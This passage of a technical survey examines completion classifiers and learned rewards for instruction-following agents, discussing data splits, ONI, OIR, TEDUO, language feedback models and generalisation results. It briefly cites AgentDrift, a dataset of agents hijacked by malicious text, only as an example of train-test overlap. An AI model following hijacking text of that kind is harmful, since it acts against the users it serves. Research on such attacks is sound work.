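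Keeping each episode entirely within the training set or the test set is not enough either, because the two sets can still share tasks and worlds. *AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of agents hijacked by malicious text, has 8,775 training runs and 1,881 test runs, but nearly every simulated world and every task template occurs in both sets. The paper acknowledges that the test measures performance on new runs, not on new tasks or worlds.

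For a completion classifier, developers should hold out whole instructions and whole environments. Holding out 20% of each, with pairs spread evenly, divides the data into four parts:

| | Training environment | Held-out environment |
|---|---|---|
| Training instruction | 64% (used for training) | 16% |
| Held-out instruction | 16% | 4% |

Developers can use the three smaller parts to measure separately how well the classifier performs on new instructions, new environments, and new instructions in new environments. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the last part contains only 4,000. If 1 in 500 is a completion, that part has 8 completions, which is far too few to estimate recall, so developers would need to collect extra completions for the test set.

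Different wordings of the same request belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. If "open the left drawer" is in training and "open left drawer" is in the test set, the test instruction is hardly new. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) applies this rule to a test of AI tutors by assigning whole families of related questions to one side. Developers should also check hindsight relabelling for held-out instructions, because a language model describing old episodes may write one and so add it to the training data. They also need a separate set of instructions and environments for choosing the threshold, since choosing it on the test set inflates the test result.

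### Labelling while the agent trains

Developers can collect and label all the pairs before training the agent, or label them as it trains. ONI, a system for the game NetHack, does the latter. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) first described it in a preprint and published a revised version in 2025. It labels text captions, which are the short messages the game displays, as follows:

1. The agent plays 480 copies of the game at once. Each observation includes a caption, such as "You kill the goblin!"
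2. The software looks for the caption in a table of stored verdicts. If it is not there, the caption joins a queue.
3. A language model on a separate machine takes the newest caption from the queue and labels it helpful or unhelpful for making progress in the game.
4. The software adds the verdict to the table. It can then look up the reward in the table or train a reward model on the stored verdicts.
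5. The agent receives a bonus for helpful captions, on top of any reward from the game. The bonus for the nth occurrence of a caption in an episode is divided by n³, so a second occurrence earns an eighth as much as the first.

The agent never waits for a verdict. The system collects about 32,000 steps per second without ONI, about 30,000 when it looks up verdicts, and 26,000 when it also trains a classifier. Over 2 billion steps, which took 19–20 hours, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model labelled about 810,000 captions, or roughly one for every 2,500 steps. The model labels the newest captions first, so its limited labelling focuses on what the agent is doing now.

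*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) compares three variants, with five training runs each. The lookup variant gives no bonus for a caption without a verdict. The classifier variant trains a small network to predict the verdict from the caption's characters and gives a bonus when the output exceeds 0.5. The ranking variant trains a preference model on the language model's choices between pairs of captions.

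The classifier did modestly but consistently better than the lookup table, and ranking brought no significant gain over the classifier. The lookup table did well because the early game repeats many of its messages. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels in one task, the lookup agent did much worse, while the classifier agent did about as well as before. Giving the language model four processors instead of one roughly doubled the number of labels but made no significant difference to any variant's performance.

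With the ranking variant, the agent learned when the researchers stored every occurrence of each caption. When they stored each caption only once, the list stopped growing at about 70,000 captions and the agent failed to learn. Zheng and colleagues suggest that removing duplicates left too few comparisons involving very common captions, such as the blank message, whose scores affect the agent constantly. The classifier variant stored one verdict per caption and still worked, so removing duplicates may be harmful only for ranking.

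ONI's labels record whether a caption is helpful in a game, not whether the agent has completed an instruction. The language model's prompt contains one fixed goal, to increase the score by killing monsters, collecting gold or descending the dungeon, and the reward model receives no instruction. The caption "You hear someone counting money" counts as helpful although the agent has achieved nothing yet. To use the same design for completion, developers would have to store a verdict for each combination of caption and instruction, so ten instructions could mean ten times as many verdicts.

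### Choosing which instructions to practise

An agent that practises only a few instructions produces useful data for only those few. Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling (OIR) uses a small buffer to choose which instructions the agent practises (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*). The agent plays Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-style game, and a language model supplies new instructions by relabelling the agent's episodes in hindsight.

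The buffer holds just 10 instructions. Before adding new ones, the software sorts them by the agent's average return on each:

- Instructions on which the agent has intermediate success come first, because they are at the limit of its ability.
- Instructions it usually fails come next.
- Instructions it has mastered come last.

The software then writes the new instructions into the buffer in that order, overwriting existing entries in rotation. When an episode ends, it picks the next instruction from the buffer uniformly at random, so the priorities affect only what enters the buffer, not how often the agent practises each entry. 64 copies of the game supply instructions, so the buffer's 10 places can fill several times over in one round. The published description does not make clear what stops later candidates from overwriting the best ones.

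Averaged over the game's original instructions, the trained agent succeeded 33.1% of the time, more than any agent it was compared with. One of those agents, trained only on the true reward for the original instructions, did better on "wake up", succeeding 90.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute OIR's weakness on "wake up" to the small buffer, since the agent can get worse at instructions that rarely appear in it. A completion classifier trained alongside such an agent would also stop receiving new pairs for those instructions, so it would make sense to keep the old pairs for any instruction the buffer drops.

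OIR bases its reward on a similarity threshold instead of a trained classifier. It counts the agent as successful when the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the instruction and a description of the latest step is above 0.9. Lower thresholds gave faster progress at first but worse results later, probably because they rewarded partial completions.

Similarity can also miss distinctions that a validator would detect. Zheng and colleagues trained one agent to collect gold without killing monsters and another to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two agents behaved almost identically when the reward was based on similarity between the texts' summed word embeddings, but differently when it used ONI's stored verdicts. OIR's encoder processes whole sentences, so it may do better than summed word embeddings.

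### Frozen and updated classifiers

Pairs collected with an early policy mostly show behaviour that becomes less typical as the agent improves. In a kitchen task, an untrained agent wanders between rooms and rarely opens the fridge, while a later one spends much of its time putting things in it. The old labels remain correct, because whether an observation shows a mug in the fridge doesn't depend on how the mug got there. But the classifier has been trained on few observations like the ones it now has to classify, and its precision and recall were measured on a mix of cases that no longer occurs.

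Labels that predict the future go out of date. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prize-winning system for robots that fold clothes, uses both these labels and completion labels. The robot's chance of eventually succeeding depends on its current policy, so the software records that prediction during the episode and never recalculates it. The completion signal keeps its full weight for old recordings. The system samples each old set of recordings 2% less often with every round of training, so a set's share halves after about 34 rounds.

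Reweighting can make old data more representative. If a kind of observation makes up 1% of the store but 20% of what the current agent encounters, each example can count 20 times as much in the loss. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this for preference models that train chatbots and summarisers. Periodically retraining the reward model with such weights gave significantly better results than baseline methods. Calculating the weights requires the probability that the original policy gave to each stored output, which is another reason to record the policy. Developers still need fresh pairs for behaviour that the early policy never produced, because reweighting cannot add missing examples.

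A frozen classifier needs no validator while the agent trains, and the reward stays the same throughout, so developers can compare agents trained at different times. But any error the agent finds in the classifier also remains. Retraining the classifier on new pairs can correct such errors, provided that someone or something labels the pairs.

ONI provides a rough comparison of frozen and continually updated reward models. An earlier system, Motif, trained a ranking model once on stored captions and then froze it. ONI's classifier variant kept learning from new captions. It matched Motif on three of four tasks and did somewhat worse on the fourth. When neither agent received any reward from the game, ONI's variant did better on three of four measures of progress. Motif's data came from an agent that had already trained for a billion steps using the game's score, so its frozen model had unusually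 good coverage. The systems also used different types of reward model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of updating.

Fresh data can also make a classifier worse. Once the agent succeeds at almost everything, the new pairs contain few failures to learn from. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* warns of this imbalance and uses weighting by μ as part of the remedy. Training only on the latest pairs can also make the classifier forget failures that the agent has stopped producing but could produce again. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this problem in language models that learn to imitate a stronger model. It draws a share ρ of the negatives from a limited pool of earlier outputs and the rest from the current policy. AGILE's store of past states similarly mixed old and new negatives.

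*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates the reward model on current outputs in each round before using it to score the rest of the data, so the scores come from a model that has adapted to the policy. A completion classifier could follow the same order, with the validator labelling a small sample of new observations each round. Holding out part of that sample for testing would show whether the update had helped on current behaviour, and a fixed test set of older pairs would show whether the classifier had become less accurate on those.

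## Can a small classifier copy a language model's judgements of text observations?

A small classifier can copy some of a language model's judgements almost perfectly and others very poorly. The closest test so far is TEDUO, in which Pouplin and colleagues trained small networks on a large language model's labels for text descriptions of a grid world. With thresholds that kept precision at 95% or more, one network detected every completion of its instruction, while another detected only a quarter.

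ONI's classifier also learned from a language model's verdicts, but those verdicts did not depend on an instruction. In TEDUO they do.

### How TEDUO labels its recordings

TEDUO (Teaching the Environment Dynamics from Unlabeled Observations) starts with 800,000 recorded steps from BabyAI, in grids of 22 by 22 tiles with nine rooms. Each step is a state, an action and the next state. The recorded agents were following various instructions, but the data contain no instructions or rewards. Developers supply a list of 500 instructions that the agents may have fulfilled along the way.

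Software writes each state as a numbered list of facts. The list for one state includes an open blue box on tile (6,8), a red ball on tile (4,19), an empty inventory, and the agent on tile (6,10). The agent has not completed "pick up a ball", because its inventory is empty. It has not completed "go to a box" either, because it is two tiles from the blue box and must be on an adjacent tile, such as (6,9).

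An optional step then simplifies the state. Llama-3-70B picks out the objects that matter for the instruction, and a program rewrites the list accordingly. For "pick up a ball", the balls become "goal objects", the keys become obstacles, and the doors lose their colours. This reduces the number of distinct states by only about 10%, but many of the remaining states differ only in facts that don't affect completion, such as the position of an obstacle. If those facts are ignored, there are about a fifth as many distinct states as before, which leaves far less to label.

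The labelling works as follows:

1. For each instruction, the software selects up to 5,000 of about 200,000 states. No two of them share the same completion-relevant facts, which makes it more likely that the sample includes some completions.
2. Llama-3-70B receives the instruction and one state, writes an analysis, and answers whether the agent has achieved the goal. It can also answer that it is unsure.
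3. A small network learns from these answers and labels the remaining states.

For 500 instructions, this takes at most 2.5 million calls to the language model. Labelling every state for every instruction would take about 100 million.

Part of the definition of completion is in the prompt. An agent counts as having reached an object if the two are one horizontal or vertical step apart, or if the object is in the inventory. The prompt also includes an instruction to write out the distance calculation. A person still had to decide what "next to" means, as Bahdanau and colleagues did for "above". The advantage over a reward program is that the rule can be written in English and the language model applies it to any object.

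In TEDUO, only the language model receives text. The software converts each state back into a grid before training the small network on it. The network has one convolutional layer, which looks at small groups of neighbouring tiles, and two further layers. By the published dimensions, it has well under a million parameters, while the language model has 70 billion. TEDUO trains a separate network for each instruction, so the network doesn't receive the instruction either. TEDUO therefore shows how well a small network can copy verdicts about text, but not whether it can interpret the text itself.

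### High precision and uneven recall

Pouplin and colleagues set each network's threshold so that precision was at least 95%, then compared six of the networks with BabyAI's own reward. The table gives their results. ROC-AUC is the probability that the network scores a random completion higher than a random other state, so 0.5 is chance. The last column, which is not in the original, gives the share of states that must have been completions for the other figures to be consistent.

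| Instruction | ROC-AUC | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a box | 0.90 | 89% | 96% | 38% | 17% |
| Pick up a ball | 0.75 | 98% | 95% | 83% | 9% |
| Open a door | 0.92 | 85% | 95% | 85% | 77% |
| Go to red door | 0.98 | 94% | 100% | 0.2% (as printed) | 6% |
| Go to the tile (5,6) | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Unknown |
| Put a box next to a blue ball | 0.64 | 100% | 100% | 25% | Below 0.7% |

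The implied share follows from counting errors. If a share m of the states are completions, the network misses m × (1 − recall) of all states and wrongly accepts m × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. These two amounts add up to 1 − accuracy, so

m = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

Accuracy can round to 100% even when the network misses three in four completions, as in the last row of the table. Suppose 400 of 200,000 states show a box next to a blue ball, and the network finds 100 of them with no false positives. It is wrong about the other 300, or 0.15% of all states, so its accuracy is 99.85%, which rounds to 100%. A network that always output "not completed" would be 99.8% accurate, which also rounds to 100%.

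Pouplin and colleagues write in the main text that the networks reach nearly 100% accuracy for BabyAI, but the average over these six instructions is 94%. For "go to red door", a network that always output "not completed" would also score about 94%. The claim holds for at most three of the six instructions, and the accuracy for one of those three means little.

The recall of 0.2% for "go to red door" may be a mistake. Every other figure in that column is a percentage, and somebody could have entered 20% as the fraction 0.2. The accuracy doesn't show which is right, because a recall of 20% would only raise the implied share of completions from 6% to 7.5%. Pouplin and colleagues repeat the 0.2% figure in their discussion and suggest that the network had too few positive examples. But completions of this instruction seem to be much more common than completions of "put a box next to a blue ball",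 for which recall was 25%. Their explanation therefore works only if the labelled sample happened to contain few completions of "go to red door".

The high ROC-AUC in the same row doesn't rule out a recall of 0.2%. Suppose 2% of the uncompleted states score slightly above nearly all the completions. ROC-AUC is then 0.98, but a threshold low enough to accept the completions also accepts those states, and precision drops to about 76%. Keeping precision at 95% would require a threshold so high that it excluded almost every completion.

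The row for "pick up a ball" must contain an error. In it, 83% of completions score above the threshold and more than 99% of other states score below it. A random completion would therefore outrank a random other state at least 82% of the time, so the ROC-AUC cannot be 0.75.

The same precision can allow different false-positive rates for different instructions. For "open a door", about three-quarters of the states apparently counted as completions, so a network that accepted every state would already have a precision of about 77%. The trained network could reach 95% while still accepting roughly 15% of the uncompleted states. For "go to a box", similar precision required a false-positive rate of about 0.3%.

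### Where the errors come from

Pouplin and colleagues attribute the classifier's errors to imperfect copying rather than to mistakes in the language model's labels. They report that those labels had 100% accuracy, precision and recall for five instructions. For the sixth, "go to a green door", precision was 88%.

It is unclear what they compared these labels with. The caption gives "LLM-generated labels" as the reference, but the discussion treats the figures as the language model's accuracy. If the reference labels came from the same model, close agreement would show consistency rather than accuracy. The caption could also be wrong, and the real reference could be BabyAI's own reward.

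Near-perfect labels are plausible in this case because the text states every relevant fact in a sentence and the prompt gives the rule for adjacency. In the MiniHack test by Pignatelli and colleagues, however, the same language model worked from text maps and found only about half of the completions. TEDUO's results therefore give little reason to expect perfect labels from less orderly text.

If a language model's error rate is e and the classifier trained to copy it disagrees with it on a share d of observations, the classifier's error rate lies between |e − d| and e + d. For example, if the language model is wrong 10% of the time and the classifier disagrees with it 5% of the time, the classifier could be wrong 5% to 15% of the time. The lower figure applies if every disagreement corrects a mistake, and the higher one if every disagreement adds a mistake.

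### Why TEDUO tolerates missed completions

TEDUO uses the classifier's labels to find good routes through the recorded data, without acting further in the environment. For each instruction, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates the value of every recorded action in every recorded state. Taking the highest-valued action in each state gives a short route to a state that the classifier labels as completing the instruction. TEDUO then fine-tunes Llama-3-8B to output the route, given the instruction and the starting state.

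One false positive can make many of these routes wrong. The discount factor is 0.7, so a reward on the third step is worth 0.7² = 0.49 and a reward on the tenth is worth 0.7⁹ = 0.04. If a wrongly accepted state is 3 steps away and a real completion is 10 steps away, Q-learning leads the agent to the wrong one. The same happens from every starting state that is closer to the wrongly accepted state than to a real completion, so the share of wrong routes may be much higher than the 5% of wrong verdicts that the precision target allows.

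False negatives again do less harm. If no other accepted completion is reachable from a starting state, TEDUO loses one training example. Pouplin and colleagues consider this a minor loss because they can generate more examples by adding instructions to the list.

The agent's results partly support this reasoning. It completed 85% of the "go to" instructions in the training grids, although the classifier for "go to a box" found only 38% of completions. But it never put one object next to another. Missed completions may have contributed to that, but a different agent trained on the same routes succeeded 7% of the time, so some of the routes must have been usable. Repeating the experiment with BabyAI's own reward in place of the classifiers would show how much the missed completions mattered.

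### What the agent learned

The next table compares the fine-tuned agent's success rates with those of a conventional neural network trained on the same routes. BabyAI's own program checked whether each attempt succeeded.

| Test | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| Training grids, training instructions | 65% | 69% |
| New grids, training instructions | 53% | 45% |
| Training grids, new instructions | 55% | 15% |
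| New grids, new instructions | 45% | 16% |

Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B succeeded 17% of the time. The best prompted model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before every action, reached 32%. An agent that simply followed the routes found by Q-learning succeeded in just 16% of attempts at the training instructions, because those routes cover only recorded states.

The new instructions had different goals, and Pouplin and colleagues also reworded them, for example by using "grab" for "pick up" and "orb" for "ball". An agent that can follow them has learned something general about language and the grid world. The new grids are a weaker test because there were only two, compared with 40 for training.

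These results don't show that the classifiers generalise. The classifier for "pick up a ball" has no input for an instruction, so it can't judge "pick up a key". To train on another instruction, developers need up to 5,000 more labels and another network. They must repeat this labelling and training for each instruction they add to improve the agent. Increasing the number of training instructions from 266 to 534 raised success on new ones from 33% to 45%.

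The agent also worked in somewhat larger grids. After training on grids of up to nine rooms, it completed 53% of the training instructions in grids of 16 rooms, but only 19% in grids of 49 rooms, the same as the original Llama model. Pouplin and colleagues could not run the conventional network on these grids because its layers require a fixed input size. The completion classifiers have a similar design, so they would presumably need retraining for larger grids too.

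TEDUO used Llama-3.1-70B instead of a small classifier in its second environment, the simulated online shop WebShop. The model scored each purchase for category, attributes, options and price. The software then combined these scores using the formula from WebShop's own reward and discarded episodes that scored below 0.6. Calling the large model every time was practical because only the final purchase in each episode needed a score. The prompt again relies on knowledge of the true reward, which a developer working with a real shop would not have.

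### Copying judgements about single actions

In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) trained a small model that takes an instruction and a text observation as input. It predicts whether the agent's latest action helped with the instruction, whereas a completion classifier predicts whether the agent has completed it. For "put two candles in the drawer", putting the first candle in the drawer is helpful but does not complete the instruction.

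This difference matters when using the output as a reward. An agent that earned a reward of 1 for every helpful action might repeatedly take out the candle and put it back. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts some instructions, the feedback model selects the helpful actions, and further training makes the agent more likely to choose those actions in similar situations. The agent doesn't accumulate rewards, so it gains nothing by repeating actions.

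To train the feedback model, Zhong and colleagues recorded an agent that had learned from demonstrations. They showed GPT-4 excerpts of up to 20 steps and asked it to list the helpful steps, so a single call could label 20 actions. They then trained Flan-T5, a 770-million-parameter language model, to predict the labels one action at a time, using equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful examples.

They tested the method in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Touchdown. In Touchdown, an agent follows directions through Google Street View images of Manhattan. GPT-4 and Flan-T5 received only text, so software first described these images in words. It divided each image into patches, used CLIP to match each patch with a phrase such as "a red brick building", and arranged the phrases by direction.

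The table shows how closely the feedback model agreed with GPT-4 in environments it was not trained on, and how often the agents succeeded there.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback model's agreement with GPT-4 (F1) | 93.2% | 83.7% | 43.9% |
| Success after demonstrations only | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Success after adding actions chosen by GPT-4 | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
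| Success after feedback in training environments | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| Success after one round of feedback in the new environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |
| Success after two rounds | 76.5% | 50.4% | 63.5% |

One round of feedback in the new environments brought the total gain over demonstrations to between 3.5 and 12.0 percentage points. That round contributed 2.2 to 10.5 points, and the earlier feedback in the training environments contributed the rest. The agent practised in the environments where Zhong and colleagues then tested it, but without new demonstrations, the true reward or further help from GPT-4. The feedback model therefore gave useful judgements about instructions it had not been trained on, which TEDUO's classifiers could not do.

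Agreement on Touchdown is very low, with an F1 of 43.9%. A model that approves every action would score higher than that if more than 28% of the actions were helpful, since its F1 is 2m / (1 + m) when a share m of them are helpful. The agent still improved, perhaps because the feedback model mostly missed helpful actions, which would only have left the agent with fewer examples to imitate. But F1 doesn't show whether the model missed helpful actions more often than it approved unhelpful ones.

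Touchdown's text is also harder to judge. An average instruction has 93 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 9 in ALFWorld, and the descriptions can leave out or misname a landmark. Zhong and colleagues assume that the text describes each scene faithfully, but acknowledge that some scenes, such as a computer screen, are hard to describe this way.

### Judging an action or choosing one

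Asking GPT-4 to judge actions worked better than asking it to choose them. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, training on actions that GPT-4 had chosen made the agent perform worse than training on demonstrations alone. However, Zhong and colleagues limited both methods to 100,000 tokens of GPT-4 output, which favours judging because listing step numbers uses fewer tokens per action than writing out the actions.

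In a second comparison, which removes this advantage, GPT-4 reviewed the same number of examples in batches and wrote down what the agent should have done. Agents trained on these corrections succeeded in 55.2% of ALFWorld tasks, 22.5% of ScienceWorld tasks and 50.2% of Touchdown tasks, well below the agents trained on GPT-4's judgements. The gap was largest in ScienceWorld, where the agent has about 1,900 possible actions at a typical step. Having more possible actions makes it harder to choose the right one, but a judge has to consider only the action the agent took.

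### The choice of teacher and of examples

The F1 figures measure agreement with GPT-4, so they don't show whether GPT-4 was right. To check this, Zhong and colleagues inspected ten excerpts from each environment by hand and did the same for Llama 2 70B, an open model. The table gives the share of "helpful" labels they considered correct and the success rate of agents trained on each model's feedback.

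| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels | 22 of 22 | 38 of 49 | 22 of 27 |
| Llama 2's labels | 18 of 56 | 38 of 79 | 24 of 62 |
| Success with GPT-4's feedback | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| Success with Llama 2's feedback | 56.0% | 47.0% | 56.5% |

Llama 2 labelled far too many actions as helpful, including opening and closing cabinets when the task was to clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop. In ALFWorld and Touchdown, agents trained on its feedback did worse than agents trained on demonstrations alone. In ScienceWorld, using the weaker model as the teacher made almost no difference, and the reason isn't clear from the experiment. The check measured only precision, since nobody counted the helpful actions the models missed.

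Both teachers are now several years old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

The observations chosen for labelling matter as well. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained Flan-T5 to estimate the value of a state, a measure of how close the agent is to finishing. They then compared its estimates with the true values in episodes where an expert chose some of the actions and the rest were random. The correlation depended on the states used for training:

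- With states drawn uniformly from a random agent's episodes, it was 0.3–0.4.
- With states from the same agent, sampled evenly across low and high values, it was 0.65–0.75.
- With states from agents that followed the expert part of the time, it was 0.78–0.85.

A random agent rarely gets close to finishing a task, so a uniform sample of its observations contains few of the states that matter most. TEDUO addresses the same problem by labelling only states that differ in facts relevant to completion. A developer with a fixed labelling budget may gain more from choosing observations carefully than from buying a few thousand more labels for near-identical states.

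Zhong and colleagues also trained a version of the feedback model that outputs an explanation with each judgement, such as that the agent has found the candle it needs. Its F1 was only 1.2 to 1.4 points lower. Explanations require more output from GPT-4 during labelling, but people can check them before the agent imitates an action.

### Later work with larger judges

Some later systems keep a large model as the judge instead of copying it. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to make much the same judgement as the feedback models. After each episode on a website, the model scores every action from −3 to +3, based on whether the action helped or harmed and how certain the model is. Developers could train a small classifier on similar scores and give the uncertain ones less weight.

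Another way to reduce computation is to prompt a smaller model. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, takes part of its reward from a 235-billion-parameter judge. On 100 recordings with human labels, this judge agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. For a 27-billion-parameter model, agreement was 89%, 76% and 78%. The largest gap was seven recordings, and the smaller model needed no labelled pairs. But it is tens of thousands of times larger than TEDUO's networks, which matters if an agent's training needs hundreds of millions of verdicts.

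A trained judge can also be more accurate than a prompted one. In *AgentRM* (2025), a trained reward model was better than a prompted language model at picking the more promising of two states on most of the text-based tasks tested. The prompted model had the advantage of being given both states together, while the trained one scored each separately.

*RLAnything* (2026) checks an 8-billion-parameter model that judges individual steps from screenshots against labels from a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. Like the comparison with GPT-4, this measures agreement with a stronger model, and two related models may well share some mistakes.

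Even a very large model's judgements can be unreliable for training another model. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, and a 235-billion-parameter model judged its predictions. The judge gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment. However, it was judging predictions, not whether an instruction had been completed.

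## Do the classifiers recognise success for unseen instructions and unseen scenes?

Completion classifiers usually work on new wordings and new combinations of familiar words, but they do much worse on words and objects missing from their training data. In a simulated house, one fine-tuned model was about 85% accurate on familiar tasks and 59% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. A new camera angle can also make a classifier fail if it was trained on pictures from a single camera, although pretraining on varied images greatly reduces this problem.

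Most of the evidence comes from simulated rooms and robots, where the classifier receives images or lists of object features instead of text.

### Four kinds of new case

Suppose a classifier has learned from one kitchen, with instructions such as "pick up the mug" and "wash the red plate". A developer could test it on four kinds of new case:

| New case | Example | What the classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
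| Reworded instruction | "grab the mug" | The knowledge that "grab" and "pick up" mean the same |
| New combination of known words | "pick up the red plate" | Word meanings that it can recombine |
| New concept | "pick up the kettle", with no kettle in the training data | A link between an unfamiliar word and an unfamiliar object |
| New scene or viewpoint | "pick up the mug" in another kitchen or from another camera | The ability to recognise the same result when it looks different |

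Many studies change several of these at once. For example, a robot in a new house often receives new combinations of objects and places too, so either change could cause a drop in performance.

Many studies also report only how well a policy performed, which is weak evidence about the classifier. A policy can fail because the task was hard to learn, even if the classifier was right. It can also succeed on a new instruction without help from the classifier, as AGILE's agent did on held-out instructions.

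### Rewards and policies in new houses

Fu and colleagues tested their claim that a learned reward carries over to new environments better than a learned policy, using 76 simulated house layouts and 14 kinds of object. Software generated commands in two forms, illustrated by "go to the cup" and "move the cup to the bed". The agent received four small pictures, one for each direction. Every pixel carried a label such as "cup" or "bed", so the network didn't have to recognise objects by their appearance. This makes a new house easier for the agent than for a robot with an ordinary camera.

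Of the 1,413 tasks, 1,004 were for training. Another 236 took place in the same houses but combined objects and locations in new ways, and 173 took place in new houses.

The main method, LC-RL, learns a reward from ten demonstrations of each training task. It compares how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, written ρ_D(s, a), with how often the best policy for the current reward would do so, written ρ*(s, a). It then changes the reward r in the direction

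Σ [ρ_D(s, a) − ρ*(s, a)] ∇r(o, a, i).

This raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the current best policy, and lowers it where the demonstrator goes less often. Calculating ρ* requires a complete map of every training house, but the trained network needs only the observation, the action and the instruction.

LC-RL outputs a score with no fixed meaning, unlike the probability from a completion classifier. A second method, reward regression, is closer to a completion classifier because it trains the same network to predict the true reward for finishing the task. Fu and colleagues treat reward regression as an upper limit, since the true reward is usually unavailable, but a developer with accurately labelled pairs could train a similar model.

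The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. In every row except the first two, a planner with a full map of the house computed the best policy for the learned reward.

| Method | Training tasks | New combinations, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to copy optimal actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| GAIL with the planner | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
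| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward regression | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

Fu and colleagues measured only success rates, not the accuracy of the rewards. But the planner finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so most of its failures must come from errors in the reward, and its success rate indirectly measures the reward's accuracy. Reward regression's success rate fell by 12 percentage points on new combinations and by 20 in new houses. The drop in new houses was about a quarter of its success rate, compared with about four-fifths for the copied policy.

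GAIL and LC-RL did equally well on the training tasks, but GAIL did worse in new houses. Fu and colleagues point out that GAIL's classifier output need not correspond to the true reward. Completion labels train a classifier more directly to recognise success.

The comparison favours the learned rewards because it assumes a map to plan with, which a robot in an unfamiliar house would not have. When the agent had to explore for itself with DQN, a standard algorithm, LC-RL's success in new houses dropped to 8.0%. The copied policy did about as well without any practice in those houses. Reward regression reached only 9.2%, because an agent moving at random almost never earned the reward for completing a task.

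Fu and colleagues then added guidance calculated from the map, which raised reward regression to 57.5% but LC-RL to only 14.9%. They suggest that LC-RL's rewards contained many small, spurious variations. A planner can ignore these if the reward at the goal is large enough, but an agent that has not yet found the goal will follow them.

In tasks such as "move the cup to the bed", the learned rewards also often gave a false positive when the agent carried the cup to the bed without putting it down.

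*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) also aimed to improve performance on new instructions and environments. The system learns a policy and a reward together, and a generator relabels recorded routes with other instructions to make the training examples more varied. The system beat several other methods by a large margin on Room-2-Room, a set of navigation instructions with images. This result again measures how well the whole system followed instructions.

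### Unseen descriptions in a simple world

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) measured the classifier's own accuracy on several kinds of unseen description. Its system, IMAGINE, acts in a flat simulated world with three objects in each scene, drawn from 32 types. The classifier receives numbers giving each object's type, colour, size and position and whether the agent is holding it, along with the changes in these numbers since the start of the episode. This input is closer to a text observation than to an image, because all the relevant facts are stated.

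The world has 256 achievable instructions, which begin with "go", "grasp" or "grow". Colas and colleagues held out 64 of them from training. At the end of each episode, a program listed every training instruction the agent had fulfilled. The software paired the final state with these instructions as positive examples, and with the other instructions it had encountered as negative examples. Since the list was complete, the negatives were correct, which would be hard to guarantee with human validators.

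The classifier uses the same small network to judge each object separately. The instruction determines which of the object's features matter, and the classifier outputs "completed" if any object scores above 0.5. The network therefore applies what it learns about "red" from a red cat to a red tree as well. When Colas and colleagues instead used a network that processed the whole scene at once, it did poorly even on the training instructions.

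The held-out instructions were of five kinds:

| What was new | Example | What the training instructions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Colour with object | "grasp red tree" | Red things and trees, but no red trees |
| Word for an object | "grasp any flower" | Nothing containing the word "flower" |
| Action with category | "grasp any animal" | Growing animals and grasping other things |
| Action with object | "grasp any fly" | Growing flies and grasping other things |
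| Action that works differently | "grow any plant" | Growing animals and grasping plants |

After 25,000 episodes, the classifier had a good F1 score on four of the five kinds. The exception was most likely the unknown word "flower", since the policy failed on it too and Colas and colleagues considered it much harder than most of the others. In "grasp red flower", the word "red" narrows the options, but to judge "grasp any flower", the classifier would have to infer that "flower" names the one object that no known word describes.

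The researchers trained the language encoder from scratch, so it had no other source of information about flowers. They measured F1 on states reached by a separately trained policy, and they warn that the classifier's accuracy may have differed in the states the learning agent visited.

The instruction "Grow any plant" shows that a classifier can handle a new instruction better than the policy does. Animals grow when given food or water, but plants need water. The policy had learned to grow animals, so it brought plants food about half the time. The classifier only had to detect whether a plant had grown, which didn't require knowing how plants grow. It rewarded the agent only for bringing water, and with practice the agent did so more often.

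The agent practised held-out instructions that the software generated by swapping words. Because "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ by only one word, the software treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable and turned "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". This practice raised the policy's success on held-out instructions from 51% to 76% without any labels for them.

Only 45% of the invented instructions were achievable. The rest, such as "grow red lamp", were impossible, so any reward for them was a false positive. When Colas and colleagues lowered the achievable share further, practice no longer brought a significant improvement.

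### Success detection as a yes-or-no question

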